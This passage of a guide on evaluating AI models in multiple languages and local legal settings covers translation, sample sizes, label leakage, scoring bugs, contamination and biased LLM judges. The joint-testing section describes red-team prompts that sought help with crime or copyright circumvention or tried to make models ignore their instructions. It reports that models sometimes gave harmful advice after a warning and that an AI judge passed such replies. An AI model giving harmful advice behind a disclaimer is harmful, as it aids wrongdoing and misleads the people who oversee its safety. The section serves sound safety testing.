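| Mixtral 8x22B | 21.6% | 43.6 points | −2.2 points | 36% |

The last column shows how poorly knowledge carries over between languages. A model that scores 30% on the same questions in both Bengali and English, with an overlap of 46%, gets about 19 out of 100 questions right in both languages and another 22 right in only one. Grading may explain part of this, because answers had to match the answer key exactly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 4.8% on the English questions because it didn't keep to the short format. The models are also about two years old, so the pattern is more useful than the scores.

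GPT-4o's scores on local questions and on translated English ones differed by up to 22 points in one direction and 14 in the other, depending on the language. Over all the languages, these differences nearly cancelled out, and the 11 models ranked in the same order on both kinds of question. That agreement is weaker evidence for a single country, because the ranking uses averages over some 30 languages and the models' scores are far enough apart, from 2.5% to 34.4%, that the order is unlikely to change. In a single language, a native test and a translated one can rank models quite differently, as SwedishFacts and translated MMLU did.

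The choice between human and machine translation hardly affected the ranking either. The rank correlation was 0.97. Three pairs of neighbouring models swapped places, but the scores within each pair were too close to tell apart. Machine translation did lower every model's average score, by 0.4 to 5.8 points (2% to 34% of its score on the human translations). No fixed correction would make up for this, because in Russian, Swedish and Urdu the models tended to score higher on the machine translations.

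MultiLoKo's German questions may concern Germany, Austria or Switzerland, so even this locally written test wouldn't give Vienna an Austrian score.

### Machine translation into 198 languages

Rajaee, Choenni and colleagues (2025) are more hopeful about machine translation in *An Empirical Analysis of Machine Translation for Expanding Multilingual Benchmarks*. They translated four tests of sentence meaning and common sense into 198 languages and compared the results with existing human translations, which cover 6 to 14 languages per test. In the introduction, they report an average rank correlation of 0.95 and average score differences under 1.5 points.

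The detailed results are less favourable. In the text, the average difference is about 2.6 points, and the ten Spearman correlations range from 0.77 to 0.99 and average 0.87. On a test of choosing story endings, the model Aya lost eight points in each of Basque, Burmese and Russian when machine translations replaced human ones.

These correlations compare languages within one model. A high figure means that the languages a model handles best under human translation are also the ones it handles best under machine translation. Unlike MultiLoKo's 0.97, it isn't evidence that models rank in the same order under both. The tests offer only two or three options, so a model can often pick the right one from a clumsy translation, which may be why the losses were mostly small. The models tested are also older than MultiLoKo's.

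Rajaee and colleagues also warn that the usual choice of test languages makes models look better than they are. Multilingual tests include a few low-resource languages, meaning those with little training text, but models tend to handle those few fairly well. On XCOPA, a test of cause and effect, the model BLOOMz averaged 63.0% in the low-resource languages the test normally covers, but 54.3% in all the low-resource languages the researchers could add. Another model, XLM-R, dropped 4.7 points. Worse translations into the added languages may explain some of this, and Aya scored slightly *higher* in the wider set on two of its three tests. Still, the published average for low-resource languages may not hold for a country whose language is missing from the test.

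### Translation faults and repairs

If a question is translated but its answer key stays in English, a correct answer can be marked wrong. *GAIA-v2-LILT* (Kim, Uhlig and Wuebker, 2026) gives an example from chess. A rook's move to the square d5 is written Rd5 in English but Td5 in German, where the rook is called a *Turm*. Translating the answer can also introduce an error. One Arabic question asked for a country's three-letter Olympic code, and the translation program turned "CUB", for Cuba, into the Arabic word for a lion cub. Either translating every answer or leaving every answer in English would cause one of these faults, so somebody has to solve each question in the new language.

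Kim and colleagues, who work for the translation company LILT, repaired machine translations of 165 tasks in five languages. The tasks require a model to search the web, read files and calculate. Simple programs checked for the wrong language, missing numbers and answers given away in the question. Language models then judged one aspect of each task at a time. A bilingual linguist reviewed every task, and a second linguist and a researcher checked the result. The team changed at least 81% of the tasks in every language.

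Scores rose by 10.9 to 32.7 points. GPT-5.4, for example, went from 47.3% to 63.6% in German, against 66.7% in English, so most of its apparent weakness in German came from the test. Some of the gains could also come from easier tasks, since the linguists changed content as well as wording. For example, the Korean version of a task about an American road trip to return empty bottles used Korean roads and a Korean recycling reward. The reviewers tried to keep the difficulty constant, but nobody can be sure they succeeded. Gemini 3.1 Pro's result changed on 67.9% of the tasks where reviewers had found a mismatch between question and answer, and on 40.6% of those with awkward wording. An office with little money should therefore check that the answers match the questions before it improves the wording.

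Ojastu, Kuulmets and colleagues (2025) give an example of careful adaptation in *Estonian WinoGrande Dataset*. WinoGrande has 1,767 test sentences, each with a gap and two nouns to choose from. In one, the test-taker must decide whether a woman in the city or a woman in the desert often sees a cactus in her yard. In the Estonian version, one woman lives on the mainland and the other on an island, and the cactus becomes a juniper. Not counting changes to personal names, only 53 sentences needed such adaptation, but the translators also fixed 89 that were ambiguous or had the wrong answer in the English original.

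Five commercial models averaged 88.2% in English, 87.8% on the adapted Estonian version and 81.4% on a machine translation. Giving the translating model a longer, more detailed prompt didn't help (81.1%). All 12 models in the study ranked in the same order on the adapted version and the machine translation made with the simpler prompt, but that order differed from the English one. Qwen 2.5 72B beat Gemma 3 27B by almost 10 points in English but scored 3 points lower in Estonian. A translated test can therefore show that a model is weak in a language, even if the test contains nothing about the country.

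Ingimundarson, Friðriksdóttir and colleagues (2026), in *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, had three linguists check samples from 12 Icelandic tests. The linguists found no valid questions in the sample from a machine-translated test of everyday situations. In samples from two machine translations of the same American science test, 20% and 55% of the questions were valid. The better translation had replaced foreign names with Icelandic ones, which turned Louis Pasteur into "Louis Guðmundsson" in a question about his work on milk. In a test supposedly produced entirely by people, the country Turkey had been translated as the bird. The linguists often knew which tests were machine-translated, which may have made them stricter, and the study didn't measure the effect on rankings. A buyer who pays for human translation should still have a native speaker check a sample.

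Better translation software helps a little. In *Recovered in Translation*, Yukhymenko, Alexandrov and Vechev (2026) had a model produce several translations and either rank or combine them. Mid-sized models scored 0.9 to 3.4 points higher on the resulting tests than on earlier translations. The paper also recommends translating a question and its options together, so that the options still fit the sentence. Where several countries share a language, *Cultivar* (2026) argues for a separate version for each place, which would give Austria its own German-language test.

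### Expert writing, and what filtering does to it

India has one of the largest tests written by local experts. OpenAI's *Introducing IndQA* (2025) describes 2,278 questions in 12 languages, including Tamil and Hinglish, a mix of Hindi and English. They cover ten areas, including food, history, and law and ethics. The 261 experts who wrote them include journalists, scholars and a chess grandmaster. Each question comes with an English translation, an ideal answer and a list of weighted criteria, all reviewed by other experts. A language model checks which criteria an answer meets, and the score is the share of available points the answer earns.

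OpenAI then tried the questions on its own best models: GPT-4o, o3, GPT-4.5 and, for some questions, GPT-5. It kept only the questions that most of them failed. This leaves room for future models to score higher, but it distorts comparisons between models.

Selecting questions that certain models fail puts those models at a disadvantage on the finished test. Suppose models A, B, C and D each answer half of the candidate questions correctly, and their errors are unrelated. A developer keeps the questions that at least two of A, B and C fail, which is half of them. A can be right on a kept question only if B and C are both wrong. That happens for 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5% of all candidates, or a quarter of the questions kept. D, which wasn't used in the filtering, still answers half of the kept questions correctly, so it scores 25 points higher than A even though the two are equally good.

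The effect is smaller with real models because they tend to fail the same questions. *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?* (Li, 2026) measured it by replacing one member of the filtering panel at a time. On a coding test, a member lost 4.1 points with a panel of eight models and 0.4 with a panel of 96. On MMLU, a member lost 6.5 points with a panel of eight and 1.0 with a panel of 64. Members of four-model panels, about the size of OpenAI's, lost roughly 8 to 10 points. These figures apply when the answers used for filtering are also the ones scored. When the models answered the coding tasks again in another format, the loss was about a third as large.

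Filtering can also lower the scores of models related to the panel members. When four of the eight panel members came from one model family instead of just one, other models in that family scored about 0.7 points lower. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) found that filtering can especially lower the scores of models built from the same base as the filter. Filtering also compressed scores on two tests into a range of 35% to 45%, where a few questions can change the ranking.

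OpenAI acknowledges that its filter could disadvantage its own models against other companies' and says it will use IndQA to track progress within a model family. The filter probably affects those comparisons too, because OpenAI used GPT-4o for all of the filtering and GPT-5 for only some of it. The test may therefore overstate GPT-5's improvement over GPT-4o. Scores in different Indian languages aren't comparable, because each language has its own questions.

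Filtering does even more harm when an office needs to know how often a model answers correctly. If a third of tenants ask simple questions, the office can't use a test without such questions to estimate how many tenants will get a right answer. It should remove questions because they are unclear or wrong, not because they are easy for models. If it has to filter with models, it should use ones it doesn't intend to compare, and publish their names and the filtering rule.

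### Writing and checking questions in a small country

Suppose an Austrian tenants' charity wants to know whether a chatbot can answer its emails. It should first write down this intended use, the score at which it would let the chatbot answer alone, and the score below which it would not use the chatbot at all. If it sets these scores after seeing the results, it could easily choose whatever its favourite model scored.

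The charity should then draw topics at random from its past enquiries, which serve as the sampling frame.

Official exams are the cheapest source of questions. They come with checked answers and sometimes pass marks for people, as in Taiwan, and Ingimundarson and colleagues recommend school materials for Iceland. But models may have trained on past exams, and exams don't cover local details such as an advice centre's opening hours. The charity could use exams for general tenancy law and commission lawyers and advice workers to write the other questions. The experts who wrote IndQA averaged fewer than nine questions each. A country with only ten available experts can't match that, but it can limit how many questions each one writes so that one person's habits don't dominate the test.

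Two people who didn't write a question should answer it without seeing the key, and mark it if they can't decide. One checker isn't enough. In the Estonian test, one annotator marked 22 sentences as undecidable and the other marked 106, but only eight were on both lists. Hupkes and Bogoychev dropped every question that either checker disputed, which works for facts with a single short answer. In law, the same rule would remove questions on points that courts haven't settled. For those questions, the correct answer in the key can be that the law is unsettled.

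### How many questions to write

To find the number of questions *n* for a chosen margin of error *m*, the charity can turn the margin formula around:

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *m*²

For an expected score *p* of 80% and a margin of 3 points, this gives 3.84 × 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.03² ≈ 683 questions. If the charity can't estimate the score, it should use 50%, which requires the most questions, about 1,067.

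To get the same margin for each of four regions, the charity needs 683 questions per region, or 2,732 in all. Dividing the original 683 among the regions would leave about 171 each, with a margin of 6 points. A charity that can't produce 2,732 questions should report one national score and treat regional differences as tentative.

The formula assumes that the questions are independent. Five questions about the same eviction aren't, because a model that misreads the facts may get all five wrong. If the charity writes five questions per case and results within a case have a correlation of 0.2, it needs 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.2 = 1.8 times as many questions, or about 1,230. Using one question per case avoids the problem.

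The formula is also unreliable for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions, according to *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025). If a model gets 20 out of 20 right, the formula gives a margin of error of zero, which is absurd. An exact calculation gives a range of 83% to 100%.

Choosing between two models takes a separate calculation, because both answer the same questions and only those that exactly one model gets right can separate them. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) provides a formula for this. With one answer per question, and an 80% chance of detecting a real gap, it comes to

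*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (*d* − *g*²) / *g*²

where *g* is the gap between the models and *d* is the share of questions that exactly one of them gets right. If *d* is 20%, a gap of 5 points takes about 620 questions and a gap of 3 points about 1,730. The charity's 683 questions would therefore usually find a 5-point difference and often miss a 3-point one. Public leaderboards have the same problem. When *evalci* (2026) reanalysed a comparison of many models, a third of the gaps between neighbours weren't statistically significant.

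### Keeping legal answers current

In Thailand, a woman died leaving no spouse, children or parents, and her sister claimed a lump sum from the social security fund. The Supreme Court rejected her claim in 2014 because the law didn't list siblings among the heirs. An amendment added them in 2015, so a model that applies the current statute will get the 2014 case wrong by finding that the sister was entitled to the money.

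The case comes from *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026), which also examined 53 legal benchmarks from 19 jurisdictions. Of these, 44 cite statutes in at least some of their answers, but only 10 date every question and only 9 identify the version of the statute. None grades a model on whether it used the right version. In the same researchers' earlier benchmark, built on the law of 2024, 2.3% of citations were outdated two years later, including one on the minimum age for marriage. That share is small, but it grows every year and can be much larger in older material. *Vietnamese Legal Ontology* (2026) found that a third of the answers in a collection of Vietnamese legal questions cite a law that is no longer in force.

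Each legal question should therefore carry the date of its facts, the provision that decides it, the text of that provision on that date, and the day a lawyer last checked it. The charity can then look up which provisions have changed and review only the questions that depend on them. A lawyer has to read each change, because many don't affect the answer. Thailand's rule that divorcing couples share property equally used to refer to "the man and the woman" and now refers to each spouse, but the property is still divided equally. Akarajaradwong and colleagues gave 13 models either the current text or the text in force at the time of the case. With the current text, the models scored 0.45 points lower out of 10 where the rule had changed, and no lower where only the wording had changed.

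Recent changes in the law also make good test questions. *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026) describes a method for finding German legal provisions amended after a model's training data ends. A language model confirms that the amendment changed a substantive detail, such as a deadline or an amount, and writes a case set after the change. If the model being tested has no access to the new text, it will probably give the old rule. The charity could report results on these questions separately to see whether its search tool finds new law.

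### Keeping part of the test private

Once questions are online, developers may train on them, deliberately or not. Akarajaradwong and colleagues published 498 of their questions, keep 500 secret for ranking models, and hold another 672 in reserve. The published files contain a marker string that lets developers filter them out of training data. If the charity wants a 3-point margin on its private set, it would need to keep all 683 questions private and have some extra ones to publish as examples. Questions from past exams belong in the public set because they are already public.

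The charity should divide new questions between the public and private parts at random. MultiLoKo's private half uses less-visited Wikipedia pages, and the models scored 21% on it, compared with 24% on the public half. The lower score may only mean that the private questions are harder. If the questions were split at random, a large gap would suggest that a model has seen the public ones.

Private questions still reach the company whose model is being tested, so the contract should forbid the company to keep them or train on them. The charity should also save every model's answers. When a statute changes and a lawyer corrects the answer key, the charity can update the dates in the affected questions and run them again. Where only the key was wrong, it can regrade the saved answers. Without these corrections, a drop in the score from one year to the next could come from the test instead of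 the model.

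## Checking the test and its grading

A test can produce a misleading score even if its questions are private and its answer key is up to date. The text shown to the model may contain the answer, the scoring program may mark right answers wrong, or the grader may be stricter in one language than in another. Ovcharov's benchmark of court decisions, *Multi-Legal-Bench*, has had the first two problems, and its current version documents both in detail.

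### Answers printed in the text

Court registries record facts about each decision, such as the type of court, the form of the judgment and the area of law. Ovcharov took decisions from five national registries (France, the Netherlands, Poland, the Czech Republic and Lithuania), asked nine models to work out these facts from the text, and used the registries' records as the correct answers. Every model scored above 99% on one Dutch task, which involved classifying a document as an *uitspraak* (a court's ruling) or a *conclusie* (an advisory opinion from the Procurator General's office at the Supreme Court).

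The task was easy because the answer appeared in the text, a flaw called label leakage. The Dutch opinions come with a line that reads "Conclusie". To measure the leak, Ovcharov wrote a program that searches the first 1,500 characters for the names of the possible answers and returns the longest one it finds, or the most common answer if it finds none. The program uses no language model, yet it scored 96% on the Dutch task and 84% on a French task about the type of court. Always giving the same answer would score 50% and 33%, respectively.

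He then replaced every grammatical form of the possible answers' names with a placeholder and reran the models on the same documents. These are the results for the Dutch task.

| | Names visible | Names masked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100.0% | 99.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 100.0% | 99.5% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 99.4% | 99.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100.0% | 95.0% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 100.0% | 84.4% |
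| Nemotron Super 3 | 99.6% | 70.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100.0% | 66.9% |
| Qwen3 235B | 99.8% | 59.4% |
| Qwen3 32B | 99.8% | 52.3% |
| Keyword search | 96.5% | 51.2% |

Qwen3 32B fell from a nearly perfect score to little better than a coin toss. Even Claude Sonnet 5's 99.9% isn't evidence of legal skill, because the masking left in the name of the Procurator General's office, which issues every *conclusie*. Ovcharov concludes that the models that kept their scores were using that name.

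The French task suggests that the placeholders did not simply make the documents harder to read. Masking cut the keyword search's score on that task from 84% to 33%, but the median model lost only 1.1 points, so models can handle the gaps when the text contains other clues.

A high score for the keyword search doesn't prove that the models rely on the same shortcut. One task was to identify the form of Polish judgments, and the hard part was telling a judgment from a judgment with written reasons. The search scored 66%, and no model beat it by more than about seven points. When the names were masked, the search fell to 33% but the models still scored 57% to 71%, so they were evidently using something else in the text.

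Some leaks come from how researchers collect documents. Every Lithuanian decision had a court portal header containing the type of case. Removing the header lowered the keyword search's score from 75% to 49%.

### How a leak makes models look equal

The gap between the best and worst models on the Dutch task was 0.6 points when the answers were visible and 47.6 points when they were masked.

A simple formula explains why. Suppose the answer appears in a share *s* of the documents and every model copies it from there. A model that gets a share *a* of the other documents right then scores

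*s* + (1 − *s*) × *a*

If the leak reveals 90% of the answers (*s*), a model that would score 60% without it (*a*) scores 96%, and one that would score 90% scores 99%. The leak multiplies every gap between models by 1 − *s*, so this 30-point difference shrinks to 3 points, and it would shrink further if more answers leaked.

Some real models copy leaked answers better than others, so a leak can also put the wrong model first. Qwen3 235B led Claude Sonnet 5 by 77.5% to 75.2% on the form of French judgments when the names were visible, but trailed it by 65.7% to 74.5% when they were masked. Mistral Large 3 led Sonnet 5 by 98.6% to 94.8% on the type of Lithuanian case, but trailed it by 88.6% to 95.7% after masking.

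The relevant result depends on the buyer's documents. A court sorting finished judgments that all have a proper heading can use the scores with the names visible, though a free keyword search may be enough. A court sorting letters from the public needs the scores with the names masked, because those letters have no heading.

### Right answers marked wrong

In Czech, a judgment on the merits is a *nález* and a procedural decision is an *usnesení*. The answer list in Ovcharov's earlier version omitted the accents from both words, and the scoring program compared spellings letter by letter. Five of the seven models tested by then used the correct accents, so the program marked their right answers wrong. Correcting the error raised the range of scores from 0.3–74.8% to 69.8–93.1%, with some models gaining up to 90 points.

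The error also produced two false findings. The earlier version ranked Nemotron Super 3 clearly first on this task, but with correct scoring it gets 77.2%, far behind Llama 3.3's 93.1%. The earlier version also reported that showing the models three solved examples raised their Czech scores by 35.8 points on average, when the examples actually lowered them by 1.9 points. The apparent gain presumably arose because the examples taught the models to leave out the accents. Ovcharov has withdrawn both findings, but online summaries of the old version still repeat claims like these.

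The current program reads only the first line of each reply. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote several lines for 370 of the 666 Czech documents and came last with 57.8%, so part of its low score comes from how it laid out its replies. Scoring rules matter even more for legal citations. The models scored 1 to 5 out of 100 at listing the provisions cited in Polish judgments when the wording had to match the registry's exactly, and 12 to 15 when only the article and the law had to match.

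Number formats can cause the same problem. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (Peter, Vilar and colleagues, 2025) examined MGSM, a set of 250 school mathematics problems translated into ten languages. GPT-5 scored 97.6% in English but only 80.0% in French. The scoring program treated a full stop as a decimal point, so it read the French "2.000" (two thousand) as 2. Allowing for French number formats raised the French score by 10 points, and correcting faulty questions raised it by another 8.4. The gap with English shrank from 17.6 points to 1.2, or three questions.

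The second part of that correction needs some caution, because the team looked for faulty translations among questions that most strong models had failed and reworked those questions until models could solve them. Choosing questions that models can solve pushes scores towards 100%, as it did in CrossLex. The 10 points gained from reading the numbers properly are not affected.

Sometimes the answer key is wrong. In the French task on the form of judgments, the registry had put 165 of the 787 decisions under "other", although 112 of them came from France's highest ordinary court and were in substance normal judgments (*arrêts*). No model matched the registry's label on more than 2.4% of the 165. Excluding them raises the models' scores from 54–78% to 69–98%. A lawyer reading a sample would probably have noticed the problem. *LEGEX*, a benchmark of 1,320 civil judgments from 19 jurisdictions,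 has experts record the facts of each case instead of relying on registry labels.

### Correcting for chance and comparing models in pairs

The classification tasks in *Multi-Legal-Bench* offer between two and eleven possible answers, and some answers are much more common than others, so the same accuracy can mean very different things. Cohen's kappa, which measured agreement between two annotators in an earlier section, can also measure agreement between a model and the answer key:

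κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of the model's answers that match the key, and *p*ₑ is the share that would match by chance, given how often the model and the key use each answer. On the Dutch task *p*ₑ is about 0.5, so the keyword search's 96.5% agreement becomes (0.965 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.93.

Kappa matters most when one answer dominates. In a Lithuanian task that involves classifying cases by subject, 59% of the cases are criminal. A program that always answers "criminal" has an accuracy of 59% and a kappa of 0. Nemotron Super 3 has a lower accuracy, 53%, but a kappa of 0.36, because it distinguishes some of the subjects.

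Ovcharov used McNemar's test to check whether one model is really better than another, which kappa doesn't show. The test uses only the documents that exactly one of the two models gets right. If the models are equally good, each should get about half of these right.

On the form of French judgments, Qwen3 235B did better on 24 documents and Claude Sonnet 5 on 6. Equal models would rarely produce such an uneven split (*p* = 0.001), so Qwen3 235B's lead of 2.3 points is probably real. Someone comparing only the two scores would have missed this, because their margins of error, about 3 points each way, overlap. On predicting the outcome of French cases, Sonnet 5 led by 3.2 points, but the documents split 173 to 147. Equal models would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in six, so this lead is less reliable even though it is larger.

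Nine models make 36 pairs per task, so at the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce almost two false differences per task if all the models were equal. Ovcharov therefore used Holm's correction, which demands stronger evidence as the number of comparisons grows. After this correction, only 2 of 12 tasks had a model that beat all the others, and these were the French and Lithuanian tasks on which masking put Sonnet 5 first instead. Even when a difference isn't due to chance, a statistical test can't show whether it comes from legal skill or from copying.

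### Questions the model may have seen in training

Unlike leakage, which gives the model the answer during the test, contamination gives it the answer earlier, because the test questions were in its training text. Developers often look for contamination by searching the training text for strings from the test. *MultiSynt/MT*, for example, searched for runs of 8 to 13 tokens. A translated question shares no such runs with the original, so this kind of search misses it.

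In *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* (2026), researchers gave four open models increasing amounts of test material in Arabic, and all four scored higher on the English MMLU. Two common methods didn't reliably detect the contamination. One gave a strong signal only for the Llama model, and the other did worse than chance. Translating a public English test into German therefore doesn't make it new to a model.

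Contamination is most harmful in languages that have only one test. *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* reports that 48 of 219 languages appear in only one dataset. (That is 22%, although the survey gives 36%.) If a model has trained on a language's only dataset, there is no other to check its score against.

Court decisions have dates, so researchers can also check for memorization by testing models on decisions published after their training data ended, which they can't have memorized. Ovcharov compared nine models' accuracy on 4,908 decisions from 2023 or earlier with their accuracy on 1,099 from 2025 onwards, matching the decisions by task and correct answer. All nine did worse on the recent decisions, by 0.3 to 3.0 points.

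The comparison between models suggests that memorization didn't cause that drop. Llama 3.3 and Llama 4 Maverick have published cutoffs of December 2023 and August 2024, so their training data can't include any decision from 2025. If memorization had helped with the older cases, their scores should have fallen more than those of models trained on both periods. They fell by 2.4 and 2.1 points, well within the range of the others, while Claude Sonnet 5, one of the newest models, had the largest drop. The drop probably came from small changes in the decisions themselves. This check would miss a small effect of memorization, but it makes a large one unlikely.

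### Language models as graders

Most benchmarks that ask for advice or essays now use an LLM judge, a language model that grades other models' answers. Many people trust these judges because they agree well with human graders in English. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reviewed 33 papers that used LLM judges in several languages or in languages with little training text. It found that researchers often relied on a single judge and tended to trust its verdicts too much.

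The most direct evidence of bias comes from giving judges the same content in many languages. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (Zhou, Resck and colleagues, 2026) used questions and replies professionally translated from English into 22 other languages. On a scale from 1 to 5, four language models gave average marks that differed by 0.4 to 0.5 points between the most and least favoured languages. Hindi and Hebrew got the highest marks, and Italian, French and Spanish were among the lowest. Reward models, which give numerical scores and help train other models, showed the same pattern more strongly. They tended to give higher scores to languages with less text on the web (Spearman correlation −0.81).

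The usual way of checking a judge doesn't detect this. Researchers show it a good and a bad reply in the same language and count how often it prefers the good one. The reward models often got more than 90% of these comparisons right. But with one pass mark for all languages, the share of replies that passed differed by up to 43 percentage points between languages. A judge that adds half a point to every Hindi reply would still rank two Hindi replies correctly, but it would pass too many of them. Adjusting the marks for each language cut the differences in pass rates by 61% on average.

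The direction of the bias isn't settled. *Fairness or Fluency?* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier studies in which judges gave *lower* marks to languages with little training text. In the paper's own experiment, seven judges had to pick the correct one of two answers to MMLU questions in 15 languages. They were most accurate in European languages and least accurate in Swahili and Yoruba, and the gaps were wider in the humanities and social sciences than in mathematics and engineering. When an English question came with one English answer and one in another language, most judges tended to prefer the English answer whether or not it was right. An office should therefore not have a judge choose between an English reply and a local one.

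Judges may also be inconsistent. According to *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026), Fu and Liu tested five judges in 25 languages and found an average Fleiss' kappa (the version for more than two sets of verdicts) of only about 0.3, with lower agreement in languages with little training text. *M-GATE* (2026) found much better agreement when a model translated English text into another language and back, and judges compared the two English versions. The judges agreed well even for Dzongkha, the national language of Bhutan, which suggests that much of the disagreement comes from difficulty reading the language. However, high agreement does not guarantee that the verdicts are correct.

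Chung and Freienthal (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Stability of LLM Judges Under Controlled Generation*, report that changing the language can reorder an LLM judge's ranking of models. Six models wrote customer-service conversations in Estonian, Finnish and Hungarian from the same scenarios, and GPT-5 mini graded them. The rankings for grammar and fluency were similar in all three languages. But the rankings for coherence, meaning whether a conversation makes sense as a whole, had a Kendall correlation of −0.06 between Estonian and Hungarian and −0.17 between Finnish and Hungarian.

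The published average marks don't support those two figures. In all three languages, GPT-4.1 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 have the highest marks for coherence, followed by the larger Llama model and then Mixtral. Only neighbours in the ranking swap places, and the correlations calculated from the averages are roughly 0.8 or more. The researchers may have used another calculation, but the averages show no collapse. Scores for how well the judge could recover the original scenario from the conversation do vary widely. Claude scored 0.36 in Finnish and 0.75 in Hungarian. But the models wrote new conversations in each language, so the difference may come from the conversations rather than the judge.

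### How a biased judge hides a gap or invents one

A judge can make two kinds of mistake: rejecting right answers and accepting wrong ones. If a model is right in a share *a* of its answers, and the judge accepts a share *r* of the right answers and a share *w* of the wrong ones, the reported score is

*a* × *r* + (1 − *a*) × *w*

Suppose a model is right 80% of the time in English and 60% of the time in Swahili. In English, the judge accepts 95% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones, so the measured score is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 77%. In Swahili, it also accepts 95% of right answers but accepts 45% of wrong ones, so the measured score is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.45 = 75%. The measured gap is 2 points, although the real gap is 20.

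The same formula shows how grading errors can create a gap between languages when the model is equally accurate in both. Suppose the model is right 80% of the time in English and Swahili, but the judge misunderstands some Swahili answers and accepts only 80% of the correct ones and 5% of the wrong ones. The measured scores would be 65% in Swahili and 77% in English, and an office might pay for more Swahili training data to fix a weakness the model doesn't have.

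### A joint test in ten languages

Government bodies from eight countries and the European Union compared an AI judge with human graders. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, January 2026) reports the results, though the testing dates from early 2025 and the models are old. The testers gave two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, prompts in English and nine other languages, including French, Japanese, Kiswahili and Telugu. The prompts were attempts to get help with crime, copyright violations or invasions of privacy, or to trick the model into ignoring its instructions. A third model judged whether each reply was acceptable, meaning safe and relevant, and whether it was a refusal. People who knew the language then checked the verdicts.

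Human graders found the two models' replies acceptable 85.1% and 73.7% of the time on average. The models did slightly worse in most other languages than in English. The judge and the human graders disagreed on 18.9% of verdicts in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin, but on no more than 5% in four of the ten languages. The most common disagreement was over replies that began with a warning and then gave the harmful advice anyway, which the judge accepted because of the warning.

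The Japanese team published full counts for 400 prompts, which show what a lenient judge does to a comparison between models.

| Japanese prompts | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable according to people | 79.8% | 92.5% |
| Acceptable according to the judge | 89.8% | 97.3% |
| Unacceptable replies the judge missed | 40 of 81 | 19 of 30 |
| Judge and people agree | 90.0% | 95.3% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.62 | 0.52 |

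The judge accepted every reply that the human graders accepted, but it also accepted about half of the Model 1 replies they rejected and almost two thirds of Model 2's. Its grades therefore put the gap between the models at 7.5 points, compared with 12.75 from the human graders. The judge agreed with the human graders more often on Model 2, at 95%, mostly because nearly all of that model's replies were acceptable. Kappa, a measure of agreement that allows for this, is lower for Model 2.

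Even these figures may overstate how reliable the judge is. The graders could see its verdicts and the model's name while grading, which probably made them more likely to agree with it. Also, 62% of the replies to this set of Japanese prompts were in English, so the judge was often grading English text.

Human graders can also create false gaps between languages. One prompt asked how a "rogue agent" in a digital war had learned to disable copyright protection. The English and French replies were similar, both listing general methods such as reverse engineering. The English grader thought the reply too vague to help anyone do it, while the French grader thought it detailed enough to act on, so the results show a difference between the two languages. Vij and colleagues found that more than 80% of the mismatches between English and another language came from real differences in the replies.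 The rest could come from differences between graders.

Local law can also change how a reply should be graded. One prompt treated copying T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* as a copyright violation. The Canadian team, which graded the Cantonese replies for Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, pointed out that the poem had been out of copyright in Canada since January 1, 2016. Helping with the request would therefore not have violated Canadian copyright law.

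### Checks before publishing a score

The Austrian tenants' charity can find most of these faults in its own test with a few days' work. Before running any model, it should run the scoring program on the answer key, which should score 100%. It can then rewrite the correct answers as a model might give them, with "ß" written as "ss", "1.200,50 €" written as "EUR 1200.50", or the answer in the second line, and run the program again. A check like this would have exposed the Czech fault in minutes.

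Next, the charity needs baselines that use no model. Suppose the test asks which of the charity's teams should handle each email. One baseline always names the busiest team, and another searches each email for the teams' names. If the search does well, the emails may contain a colleague's forwarding note that names the right team. The charity should remove such notes, mask the teams' names and run several models again, because one model's result can't show how much the others relied on the leak. For multiple-choice questions, it should also run a model on the answer options without the question. In earlier work, Ovcharov found that models could solve legal exams from the options alone, and that removing the questions one model solved this way didn't stop the next model from solving some of the rest the same way.

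If an LLM judge grades the replies, local lawyers have to check a sample. Chung and Freienthal suggest about 100 expert ratings in the target language. A random sample of 100 may contain very few replies that the judge rejected, so it is better to draw 100 from the accepted replies and 100 from the rejected ones. Suppose the judge accepts 75% of replies, and the lawyers find that 76 of the 100 accepted replies and 12 of the 100 rejected ones are right. The corrected score is 0.75 × 76% + 0.25 × 12% = 60%, with a margin of error of about 7 points. The charity has to repeat this for each model and each language it compares, because the judge's mistakes may differ between them.

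The lawyers shouldn't see the judge's verdict or the name of the model. Two of them should grade some of the same replies so that the charity can report how often they agree. If the charity compares German and Turkish replies, at least one grader who reads both languages should grade replies in both. Otherwise, a difference in scores may only show that one grader is stricter.

Finally, the charity should compare each model's accuracy on questions based on cases from before and after its training cutoff. It should include a model with a later cutoff as a control and set aside questions where the law has changed, since a model that hasn't seen the new text would get those wrong whether or not it had memorized older cases. With 100 questions from each period and an accuracy of about 80%, the difference has a margin of error of about 11 points, so this test can reveal heavy memorization but not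 a slight advantage from it.
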